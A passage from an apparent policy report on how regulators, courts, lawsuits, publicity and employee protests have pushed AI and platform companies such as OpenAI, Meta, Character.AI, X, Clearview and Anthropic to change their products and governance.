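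Companies take compulsory orders more seriously. In February 2026 Ofcom demanded figures from Meta, TikTok and X on how many posts they had removed and how many users had seen harmful material. All three challenged the demand in court. *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that X called it the "most burdensome" request it had received from any regulator, and that Meta complained it had no clear regulatory purpose. Ofcom answered that it needed the figures to judge whether the new law was working and had already narrowed the request. The High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal battle against UK watchdog*.

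The penalty for ignoring such an order can be small. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks but only £30,000 for failing to answer an information request.

The FTC has used both stronger forms on AI companies. In 2025 it issued orders for a study. In 2026 it opened an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and others, which CBS News reported on 30 September in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Subpoenas followed in October.

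### Teenagers and chatbots

Character.AI runs an app on which people create and talk to fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months in intense conversations with one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had also killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

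Between the two lawsuits, Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the next day and gave Meta about five weeks to produce its records.

| Date | Pressure | Change by a company |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Character.AI announces new safety measures |
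| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, and the state's attorney general opens an investigation | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes Meta's guidelines | Meta has already deleted the passages on romance with children |
| 15 August | Hawley opens his investigation | |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about harm to children | |
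| 26 August | The Raines sue OpenAI | OpenAI says parental controls are coming |
| 29 August | | Meta says its chatbots will avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers |
| 2 September | | OpenAI promises the controls within a month |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about children's safety | |
| 11 September | The FTC issues its orders | |
| 16 September | Parents testify at Hawley's hearing | OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
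| 29 September | | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 13 October | California adopts a law on companion chatbots | |
| 28 October | Hawley and others introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors | |
| 29 October | | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

The FTC (2025) used its 6(b) power, which lets it conduct wide-ranging studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, to send orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how the companies make money from engagement, approve characters, test for harm to children and enforce their age limits. The orders did not require any company to change a chatbot.

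### Inquiry, lawsuit or publicity

Meta's deletion is the easiest change to explain. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and before the article appeared, when Hawley, the 44 attorneys general and the FTC had not yet made their demands. Meta gave up almost nothing by deleting them, which fits the other quick reversals that followed publicity. Its broader limits two weeks later are harder to attribute, because Hawley and the attorneys general had made their demands by then.

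The FTC's orders came too late to explain the first promises from Meta or OpenAI. Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry* notes that both companies had announced new restrictions the week before. They might have been warned privately, but the first press reports that the FTC was preparing to question them appeared on 4 September, after OpenAI had set its deadline.

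OpenAI mentioned parental controls on the day the Raines sued, so the lawsuit probably explains the timing. But The New York Times told the family's story the same day, and the lawsuit was itself news, so nobody can separate its legal effect from the effect of the publicity. OpenAI may also have started work on the controls earlier.

Character.AI's concession was the largest and has the most possible causes. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) mentions both the lawsuits and regulatory pressure. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. It had a good reason to leave them out, since its opponents could have presented the change to a jury as an admission that the product was dangerous.

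The dates suggest that lawsuits alone were not enough to make Character.AI end its chatbots' conversations with teenagers. The company faced lawsuits for a year and responded with filters, warnings and a separate model, all of which let teenagers keep chatting. It ended those conversations only after the FTC's orders, a new state law and a bill that would have forced it to. Ending them was also easier because, by the company's own count, under-18s were less than a tenth of its users.

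xAI offers a rough test of what an inquiry does without a lawsuit over a teenager's death, since it received the same FTC order. In January 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Grok and found that its Kids Mode did little to block sexual material. That suggests that the order had not moved xAI very far in four months. Musk also minds criticism less than most executives do, so the comparison cannot show how the others would have behaved if nobody had sued them.

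The inquiries therefore did not start these changes, though they probably helped to push Character.AI from adding safeguards to removing the feature.

### How the changes have held in 2026

None of the three companies is known to have returned to its old rules. A guide by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, says Character.AI's service for teenagers has restricted chat features and a two-hour daily limit. Meta tightened its rules in January 2026 by suspending teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a version with parental controls. A trial in New Mexico over child safety on its apps was about to begin and may have influenced the decision. The same month, OpenAI began estimating which ChatGPT users are under 18.

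Each rule works only if the company can tell which users are children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) described questions about Character.AI's age checks the day after the company announced the ban. A Washington Post columnist got around OpenAI's first parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Estimating users' ages should make that workaround less useful, but errors in the estimates will let some teenagers through and restrict some adults.

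The reasons for keeping the rules have also changed. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that companion chatbot companies had settled five wrongful-death cases by August 2026. A settlement removes one source of pressure, but California, New York and Connecticut have since adopted laws on these chatbots, and California's lets people sue without waiting for a regulator. If Character.AI reopened its chats to teenagers now, it would take a legal risk that did not exist when the first families sued.

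### When the company needs the regulator's consent

Most inquiries let a company carry on while officials ask questions. OpenAI was in a weaker position during its restructuring because it could not safely go ahead until two state attorneys general agreed not to object.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in Delaware and has its headquarters in California. Both states supervise charities, and Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of its business and turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Delaware began reviewing the plan on 9 October 2024.

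SoftBank, the Japanese investor leading OpenAI's $40 billion funding round, could cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. The attorneys general could therefore put $20 billion of the funding at risk by taking their time.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. They had an interest in taking the credit, but OpenAI also cited its talks with both offices, along with the views of civic leaders. Musk had also sued to stop the conversion, and a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had petitioned California to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the petitioners of "serious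 misconceptions". The petitioners could not block the deal themselves, but the attorneys general could have gone to court to try.

Negotiations continued until late October, when both states agreed not to object. The main conditions, from Delaware's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), are:

- The nonprofit keeps its sole power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors.
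- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the financial interests of shareholders.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. Within a year, at least one other director must also serve only on the nonprofit's board.
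- The nonprofit gives California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a weakening of its own power to appoint directors or a move out of the state.
- Senior managers meet California's officials every quarter if asked, and the company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year.
- OpenAI continues to take measures to reduce risks to teenagers.

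The promise about teenagers is the vaguest of these conditions. It specifies no measure or standard, so OpenAI could satisfy it with almost any safeguard. The other conditions are much more specific. They determine who has power over a release, which is a deeper change than removing a feature. California can enforce its agreement in a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

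Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit and the business still share most of their board members. The attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's power to overrule the executives, but they could not make its directors use that power. The nonprofit may also give up the special shares that carry its control, although it would notify California first.

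This kind of pressure would work even on an owner who does not care what critics think, provided he wants something an official can withhold and the official has authority over the conduct in question. SpaceX needs government permission to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, but the agencies that grant it have no general authority over what Grok generates.

### What publicity adds

Regulators can also put pressure on companies they have never contacted by publicising what they found at others. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules. From 2009, its offices issued press releases about violations when the penalty reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff are much alike except for the publicity,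 so Johnson could compare what happened around each.

After a press release, OSHA found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Johnson estimated that the agency would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. An earlier draft, *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017), gave a conservative estimate of at least 40. The number evidently depends on the method, but even 40 inspections cost far more than a press release.

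*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that the improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Employers seem to have feared that workers would use the news to demand safer conditions or higher pay. If embarrassment alone had caused the improvement, workplaces in areas with weak unions should have improved too. This fits the earlier model of an indifferent owner.

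OSHA announced violations that it had already found and penalised. The FTC accused nobody when it announced its chatbot study, so its announcement probably affected other companies less than OSHA's did. Few AI workers belong to unions, though the most skilled have bargaining power of their own because rivals want to hire them.

### X's promises to Ofcom

Regulators often end an inquiry by accepting a promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when companies keep such promises, using data on US industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves when officials watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a history of poor compliance were significantly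 less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats may arise because threatened companies promise whatever will get the regulator to leave them alone, or because companies that volunteer already meant to comply.

In May 2026 X made a promise of this kind about illegal hate and terrorist posts. Ofcom (2026) accepted these commitments:

- X will review posts that people report through its British reporting tool within 24 hours on average, measured over three months.
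- It will review at least 85% of them within 48 hours.
- It will block access in Britain to accounts reported for illegal terrorist posts if it decides that banned terrorist organisations run them.
- It will consult experts about its reporting systems, after several groups said they couldn't tell whether X had acted on their reports.
- It will send Ofcom performance figures every quarter for a year.

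Close monitoring is the condition most clearly met here. Ofcom receives regular figures, plans its own tests and is examining other large platforms too. Short and Toffel's other findings are less encouraging, because X had a poor record on moderation and had not volunteered. The Good Law Project, a campaign group that had complained to Ofcom, says that X "buckled" under the threat of huge fines and a formal investigation. The group has an interest in claiming a victory, but The Next Web's *Musk’s X commits to UK regulator on hate speech* also describes months of escalating pressure.

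X met both speed targets in its first quarterly report, in October. Ofcom had not yet checked the figures against its own tests, but it saw signs of improvement since the start of the year. It still doubted how well X removes illegal material, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Punto Informatico adds that the same posts seemed to be reappearing, and that the experts gave mixed accounts of whether X had kept working with them.

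The targets measure how quickly X reviews a report, so X could meet them despite these problems. The Good Law Project described them as deadlines for removal, but X promised only to "review and assess" the posts. The average also allows long delays. If X reviewed 85% of reports in six hours and the rest in five days (invented figures), its average would be about 23 hours and it would meet both targets. A company that cares only about what the regulator measures has no reason to do better. X's promise to supply the figures will also expire after four quarterly reports.

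## Court orders, national bans, fines and damages

If X breaks its promises to Ofcom, the regulator still has to open a case before it can punish the company. A company that disobeys a binding order, however, can owe money or lose all its users in a country almost at once. How much such a penalty influences an owner depends on how large it is, how likely he is to bear it, and how soon.

### Size, chance and delay

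The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment*. He later recalled that the idea came to him when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between a car park and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the price of the car park against the fine and the chance of getting one, and parked on the street. (He did not get a ticket.)

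In Becker's theory, a penalty's deterrent effect depends on its size multiplied by the chance that the offender will bear it, which is the pL of the earlier model. If the authorities catch only one offender in five, the fine has to be five times as large to deter as well as one that every offender pays. An offender who enjoys risk responds more to a percentage increase in the chance of punishment than to the same percentage increase in its size. In a 2013 review of the evidence on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the sentence.

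For a company with good lawyers, the deterrent effect of a fine depends on the chance of having to pay it after every appeal and on how long the appeals take. Suppose a regulator fines Larkspur $200 million for its voice-cloning tool, which makes a profit of $40 million a year. Larkspur can appeal for five years, and its lawyers think the fine has a 30% chance of being upheld, so the expected payment is $60 million. If Larkspur can earn 10% a year on its money, $60 million due in five years is worth about $37 million today. The tool's profits over those five years are worth about $150 million today, so an owner indifferent to the harm would appeal and keep selling it.

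Suppose instead that a court blocks Larkspur in one country until it turns cloning off, and the block costs the owner $200,000 a day starting tomorrow. Cloning earns about $110,000 a day, so he loses money every day he keeps it on. After about six months, the block would have cost him more than the $200 million fine is worth today.

He also gains more by conceding to a block than to a fine, because conceding ends the block. Larkspur owes a fine for past conduct whether or not it changes anything, so the fine affects its later conduct mainly by making the threat of another fine more credible.

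A penalty that is too small may even encourage the conduct it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment at Israeli day-care centres. When some centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they felt they were paying for the extra time. The experiment did not involve companies, but an owner who can easily afford a fine may also treat it as a price.

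### Brazil blocks X

Alexandre de Moraes, a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, led investigations into online attacks on the country's democratic institutions. The investigations covered supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro, some of whom had stormed government buildings in January 2023. Moraes ordered X to block a number of accounts. In April 2024 Musk said he would lift the restrictions even if X had to leave Brazil. About a week later, X's lawyers told the court that the company would comply, but by August it was refusing orders again.

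- In August Moraes ordered X to block more accounts, including a senator's. X refused. Moraes raised the fines and threatened to arrest the company's legal representative in Brazil.
- On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office but kept the service running. That left nobody in the country to receive court orders, although Brazilian law requires foreign companies to have a representative there.
- On 28 August Moraes gave X 24 hours to name one. X's Brazilian accounts held too little to cover its fines, so he also froze those of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. He reasoned that Musk's companies formed a single economic group, though X and SpaceX were then separate.
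- On 30 August he ordered internet providers to block X, and set a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000) for anyone who used a VPN to reach it. A panel of five justices, including Moraes, upheld the block unanimously three days later.
- Starlink at first refused to block X for its own customers, but gave in on 3 September.
- On 13 September Moraes released the frozen accounts, after the court had taken 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from X and Starlink.
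- On 18 September many Brazilians could suddenly use X again because it had changed a network supplier. X called this inadvertent. Moraes set a new fine of five million reais a day.
- On 20 September X named a legal representative. It also blocked the accounts and settled the remaining fines, which brought the total to about 28.6 million reais, or $5 million.
- On 8 October, 39 days after ordering the block, Moraes lifted it.

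This is the clearest test of a controlling owner. Musk had called Moraes a dictator and posted a fake picture of him behind bars, so Musk could not give in without embarrassment. Many of his supporters admired the fight, which suggests that his w was below zero. Criticism and several months of fines had not produced lasting obedience, but three weeks after the block began, X started to accept the court's terms, and it eventually accepted all of them.

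Which part of the punishment worked is harder to determine. Moraes had released Starlink's accounts a week before X named its representative, so the freeze alone cannot explain the decision. The block still cut X off from an audience of roughly 20 million people, and more than two million new users joined the rival network Bluesky within days after the block began. But Moraes could have seized Starlink's money again, and the new daily fine came just before X complied.

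A block also works only on a company that values its access to the country. In February 2025 Moraes made similar demands of Rumble, a video platform that had returned to Brazil that month after withdrawing for more than a year. Rumble refused, sued him in Florida and accepted the block.

#### The free-speech objection

Moraes's critics object that he ordered X to block whole accounts, including some that belonged to elected politicians, which silenced lawful posts along with any illegal ones. Many of the orders were secret, so the public could not judge them, and Moraes both directed the investigations and ruled on the results. Critics also argue that the fine for using a VPN threatened ordinary people who only read posts, and that freezing Starlink's bank accounts punished a company with other shareholders for X's conduct.

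Moraes's defenders reply that X could appeal but had no right to choose which rulings to obey, and that the other four justices on the panel agreed with him about the block. They also point out that the danger was real. In September 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup. The US government sided with the critics and sanctioned Moraes in July 2025, but lifted the sanctions that December.

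The defenders are right that a company cannot ignore a court because its owner disagrees with the judge. That is a weaker justification for secret orders or for fining readers. A block can also force a company to obey unfair orders as well as fair ones. In May 2023, on the eve of an election in Turkey, Twitter restricted some posts there at the government's request. Musk said the alternative was for Turkey to slow down the entire service.

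### Italy and ChatGPT

OpenAI complied with a national regulator's order even faster. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, subscribers' payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, had not told them about it, and did nothing to keep out children under 13. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users at the end of the month.

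In April the Garante published a list of conditions for ending the ban, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had made several changes:

- It published an explanation of what personal data it used for training.
- It gave Europeans, including people who had never used ChatGPT, a form for objecting to this use of their data.
- It let people ask it to delete false information about them, since it said it could not reliably correct the model.
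- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent.

The order very likely caused these changes, because they closely followed the Garante's list and some appeared only in Italy or in Europe. OpenAI also had reason to hurry because other European regulators had begun asking similar questions. But a child could get past the age check by clicking a button, and OpenAI did not have to retrain any model or stop using Europeans' data.

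In December 2024, 20 months after the ban, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The ban, by contrast, lost OpenAI customers every day, and the company changed the product within a month.

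### The EU's €120 million fine on X

The European Commission fined X on 5 December 2025, after a two-year investigation. It was the first fine under the Digital Services Act. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* divides the total into three parts:

- €45 million for the blue checkmark. Twitter once gave this badge to notable people and organisations whose identity it had confirmed. X sells it to subscribers, and the Commission found that this misled users and exposed them to scams.
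- €40 million for denying researchers access to public data that the law entitles them to.
- €35 million for an archive of advertisements that was too unreliable for outsiders to check who was advertising what.

TechSpot reported that Musk replied "Bullshit" to the Commission's announcement and wrote the next day that the EU should be abolished. X also closed the Commission's advertising account. This had no practical effect because the Commission had stopped advertising on X in October 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s X Blocks EU Ads Account After €120m Fine*.

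American officials also criticized the Commission. Fortune's *Elon Musk’s X fined $140 million by EU for breaching digital regulations* (2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance's complaint that the Commission wanted to fine X "for not engaging in censorship". The free-speech objection is much weaker here than in Brazil, because the three breaches concern a badge, an archive and access to data, and X could fix all of them without deleting any posts.

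#### What X has changed

Despite the insults, X submitted its proposal for the badge in March 2026. The Commission had given it 60 working days to explain how it would deal with the badge and 90 to submit a plan for the other two breaches, according to The Tech Outlook's *EU Commission issues a fine of €120 million to X*.

Accounts differ on whether X also paid the fine. TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026) reported on 19 March that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the payment. But X could have provided a financial guarantee instead while it appealed, and eleven days later Alaphilippe complained in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (2026) that the Commission would not say which X had done. Alaphilippe, who runs a group that researches disinformation, argues that X has little reason to fear a regulator so reluctant to announce its own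 successes.

In July the Commission accepted X's plan for its advertisement archive and researchers' access to data. X promised better search tools, more information about each advertisement, faster decisions on researchers' applications, and free access to data for those it approves. It will also stop forbidding eligible researchers to collect public posts automatically. An outside auditor will check the results. A board of national regulators had advised that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission clarified several points and then accepted the plan. X has until January 2027 to carry it out, and most of the work remains to be done.

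The badge is the only part that has visibly changed. In the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, X now calls badge holders "Premium" users instead of "verified". On a help page about the change, X says, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." Before giving subscribers the badge, X checks that they have a confirmed phone number and show no signs of deception, but it does not check their identity. BEUC, a European consumer group, found that nearly all the accounts it saw promoting dubious investments had the badge.

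Changing the label removes a false statement that was a large part of the Commission's complaint. But users who remember what the badge used to mean may still trust a scammer who has bought one. The change is another partial concession, and X gave up almost nothing by making it, since people can still buy the badge.

The size of the fine helps explain this. €120 million was then about $140 million, roughly what SpaceX's AI business took in every 40 hours in the third quarter of 2026. X also owed the fine for past breaches, regardless of what it did next. The law provides a stronger reason to cooperate now, because the Commission can charge a company that disobeys its decision up to 5% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. At that quarter's rate, 5% of the AI business's revenue alone would be about $4 million a day. An owner who expected such a penalty would meet the deadlines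 and offer the cheapest change that the Commission might accept.

#### The challenge in court

In February 2026, X and Musk asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026) reports that X called the investigation "incomplete and superficial" and accused officials of "prosecutorial bias". The case continues even though the Commission has accepted X's plan.

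In September the US government applied to join the case on Musk's side. Its main concern is who counts as the offender. The Commission based the fine on the turnover of X's holding company or of the whole "single economic unit" that Musk ultimately controls, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The department objects that this includes Musk personally and his American companies that have nothing to do with X. It argues that courts should not normally disregard a company's separate legal identity to act against its shareholders. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the decision, according to Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

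The same question arose when Moraes froze Starlink's accounts. If regulators can count only the company that broke the rule, an owner of several companies can limit his losses by keeping a risky service in a small one, but if they can count everything he controls, they may penalize him through a business that did nothing wrong. The question matters less for X now that it belongs to SpaceX, because a regulator could use the parent company's turnover without involving Musk's other companies. But the ruling will affect how large a fine the Commission is willing to impose in its investigation of Grok.

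### Clearview's unpaid fines and Anthropic's $1.5 billion

Clearview AI, based in New York, copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool that searches them for a matching face. Data protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million, and Clearview has never paid most of it. The company says European law does not apply to it. Pi and colleagues attribute its defiance to its lack of offices or assets in the EU. The Dutch regulator has considered holding the company's directors personally liable, which might work if they travel to Europe.

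Clearview behaved differently in Illinois than in Europe. Illinois law lets people sue a company that collects their face data without consent, and it sets the damages in advance. In 2022 Clearview settled a case with the American Civil Liberties Union by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved the settlement of a separate class action. Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, so it gave the people in the photographs a claim on 23% of the company, worth about $52 million at the time. The owner and the product were the same in both places, which is good evidence that Clearview's response depended on whether a court could enforce its decisions against the company.

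The law was much easier to enforce against Anthropic. Three authors sued it in California in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was lawful, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from the more than seven million pirated copies it had downloaded. The next month he let the authors sue on behalf of almost everyone whose books were in two of the pirate collections and set a trial for December.

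American copyright law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was deliberate. With about 480,000 eligible works, Anthropic faced a minimum of roughly $360 million if it lost and a theoretical maximum of $72 billion. Even a 5% chance of the maximum would mean an expected loss of $3.6 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. The court gave the settlement final approval in July 2026.

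| | Clearview in Europe | Clearview in Illinois | Anthropic in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets within reach | None known | The company itself | The company, its revenue and $13 billion in new investment |
| Who could enforce | Regulators that could fine it but not collect | State and federal courts | A federal court with a trial date |
| Legal claim | Clear to regulators, but Clearview denied that the law applied | A state law with damages set in advance | Piracy, with damages for every book |
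| Result | Fines mostly unpaid | Limits on sales, and a 23% stake | $1.5 billion, and the files destroyed |

When a law sets damages in advance, claimants don't have to prove how much each person lost. An author would struggle to show what one pirated copy cost her, and a woman whose face is in Clearview's database would find it even harder to show her loss. Many people harmed by AI products have no such law to rely on. The families who sued Character.AI and OpenAI over teenagers' deaths had to argue that a chatbot's words caused the deaths, which is a much harder case to make.

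The settlement cost Anthropic money but did less to change its conduct. Court records show that in February 2024, six months before the authors sued, Anthropic hired a former Google executive to obtain books. It then bought and scanned millions of printed books. The settlement did not require it to retrain Claude, and Alsup's ruling allowed it to train on books it bought. The lawsuit may have had more effect on its rivals, who now know what a library of pirated books can cost.

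## Employees who protest, threaten to leave or resign

AI researchers have power that most workers lack, because few people know how to train a frontier model and rivals pay a great deal for those who do. A company that loses a lawsuit can pay the damages and carry on, but it can't last long without the people who build its models.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave, which gives complaints more time to work. Managers also listen more carefully to people who might leave. But if those who care most leave first, hardly anyone remains to complain. Hirschman had noticed this with Nigeria's railways. Customers who disliked the service switched to lorries, and because the railway could rely on public money, its managers had little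 reason to improve it.

In the earlier model, a threat to leave is part of pL, so it can influence even an owner who ignores criticism. It should work best under four conditions:

- The company would struggle to replace the people who make the threat.
- They act together.
- They have somewhere else to go.
- They ask for something the company can grant at a bearable cost.

Which employees leave may matter more than how many. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes its author's attempt to stop a military contract from inside the company. Turner reasoned that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might give in to a few stars. Turning off voice cloning would cost Larkspur $40 million. Suppose replacing each engineer would cost it $200,000 and losing its chief scientist would cost $50 million. The indifferent owner would let 100 engineers leave, because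 replacing them would cost only $20 million, but he would turn off voice cloning to keep the chief scientist.

| Dispute | What staff did | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signed a petition and several resigned | An end to a drone-footage contract | Google let the contract lapse and made a weapons pledge, which it removed in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 of 770 threatened to leave | Altman's return | He returned within five days and is still chief executive |
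| Google, 2024 | Dozens protested in its offices | An end to an Israeli government contract | Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 people |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Former staff spoke to the press | Freedom to criticise the company | OpenAI dropped its restrictions within a week |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Small groups protested for more than a year | An end to work for Israel's military | Microsoft withdrew some services from one unit |
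| Google, 2026 | About 1,000 signed a letter | No classified military work | Google signed the contract and kept it |

### Two victories at OpenAI

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The chief executives of Microsoft and Salesforce were both trying to recruit them, according to Jones's *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (2023). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

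The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the signers alleged the board had said letting OpenAI be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. That position had some logic for a nonprofit whose stated duty was to humanity. But if nearly all the employees had moved to Microsoft, they could have built similar models there without nonprofit oversight. The threat therefore removed much of the board's reason to resist.

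The employees' pressure did not clearly improve safety at OpenAI. The board was the only body that could overrule Altman, the chief executive, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

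Former OpenAI employees won a smaller change in May 2024. On 17 May Vox reported that the company had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised the next day. By 23 May OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not take their shares and was releasing most of them from the promise.

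Nobody had organised a mass threat to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and his refusal helped make its terms public. OpenAI gave up little by dropping the terms, since it said it had never taken anyone's shares. Keeping them might have deterred recruits, who would have wondered whether the company could take back their pay.

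Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI, resigned that same week. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI broke up the team. Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, it created the Safety and Security Committee that the 2025 agreement with state attorneys general refers to. Altman sat on the committee for its first few months. The committee's timing suggests that the departures had some influence, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and had reason to announce better oversight.

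### Google's weapons pledge

Google's employees had a similar success in 2018, when they petitioned against Project Maven, under which Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that roughly 4,000 signed. In June, about two months after the petition became public, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles promising not to build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. In October it dropped out of the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, citing the principles, though it also lacked some of the security approvals the work required.

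Google removed the pledge on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, co-wrote the announcement. He argued that companies should work with democratic governments to keep them ahead in AI.

By then staff had less power to object. In an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), Laura Nolan, who had resigned from Google over Maven, said that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' position and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests. Losing these channels makes it harder for employees to find one another and act together.

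### How a contract can close off protest

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a shared $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. In April 2024 Google employees who opposed the contract occupied company offices in New York and California. Google called the police. It dismissed 28 people the next day and about 20 more within a week. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, which some of them disputed.

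The protesters were few, and most were probably easier to replace than leading AI researchers. They also faced an obstacle that the Maven campaign did not, because the contract bans Google from withdrawing services, as Pi and colleagues point out. Maven's opponents only had to persuade Google not to renew a contract, but here Google would have to break one and pay for doing so, which makes C much larger. Executives can also tell staff that the decision is no longer up to management.

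This was deliberate. When Israel announced the deal, a lawyer at its finance ministry said the terms would stop the companies from shutting off services because of a boycott. A customer that expects protests can therefore guard against them in the contract. Staff who want to prevent such a contract have to object before the company signs it, but they often do not know it is being negotiated.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

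Microsoft's decision in September 2025 can look like a victory for the group of employees who had demanded for more than a year that the company stop working for Israel's military. They interrupted its fiftieth-anniversary event in April 2025, and Microsoft dismissed two of them. In May, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

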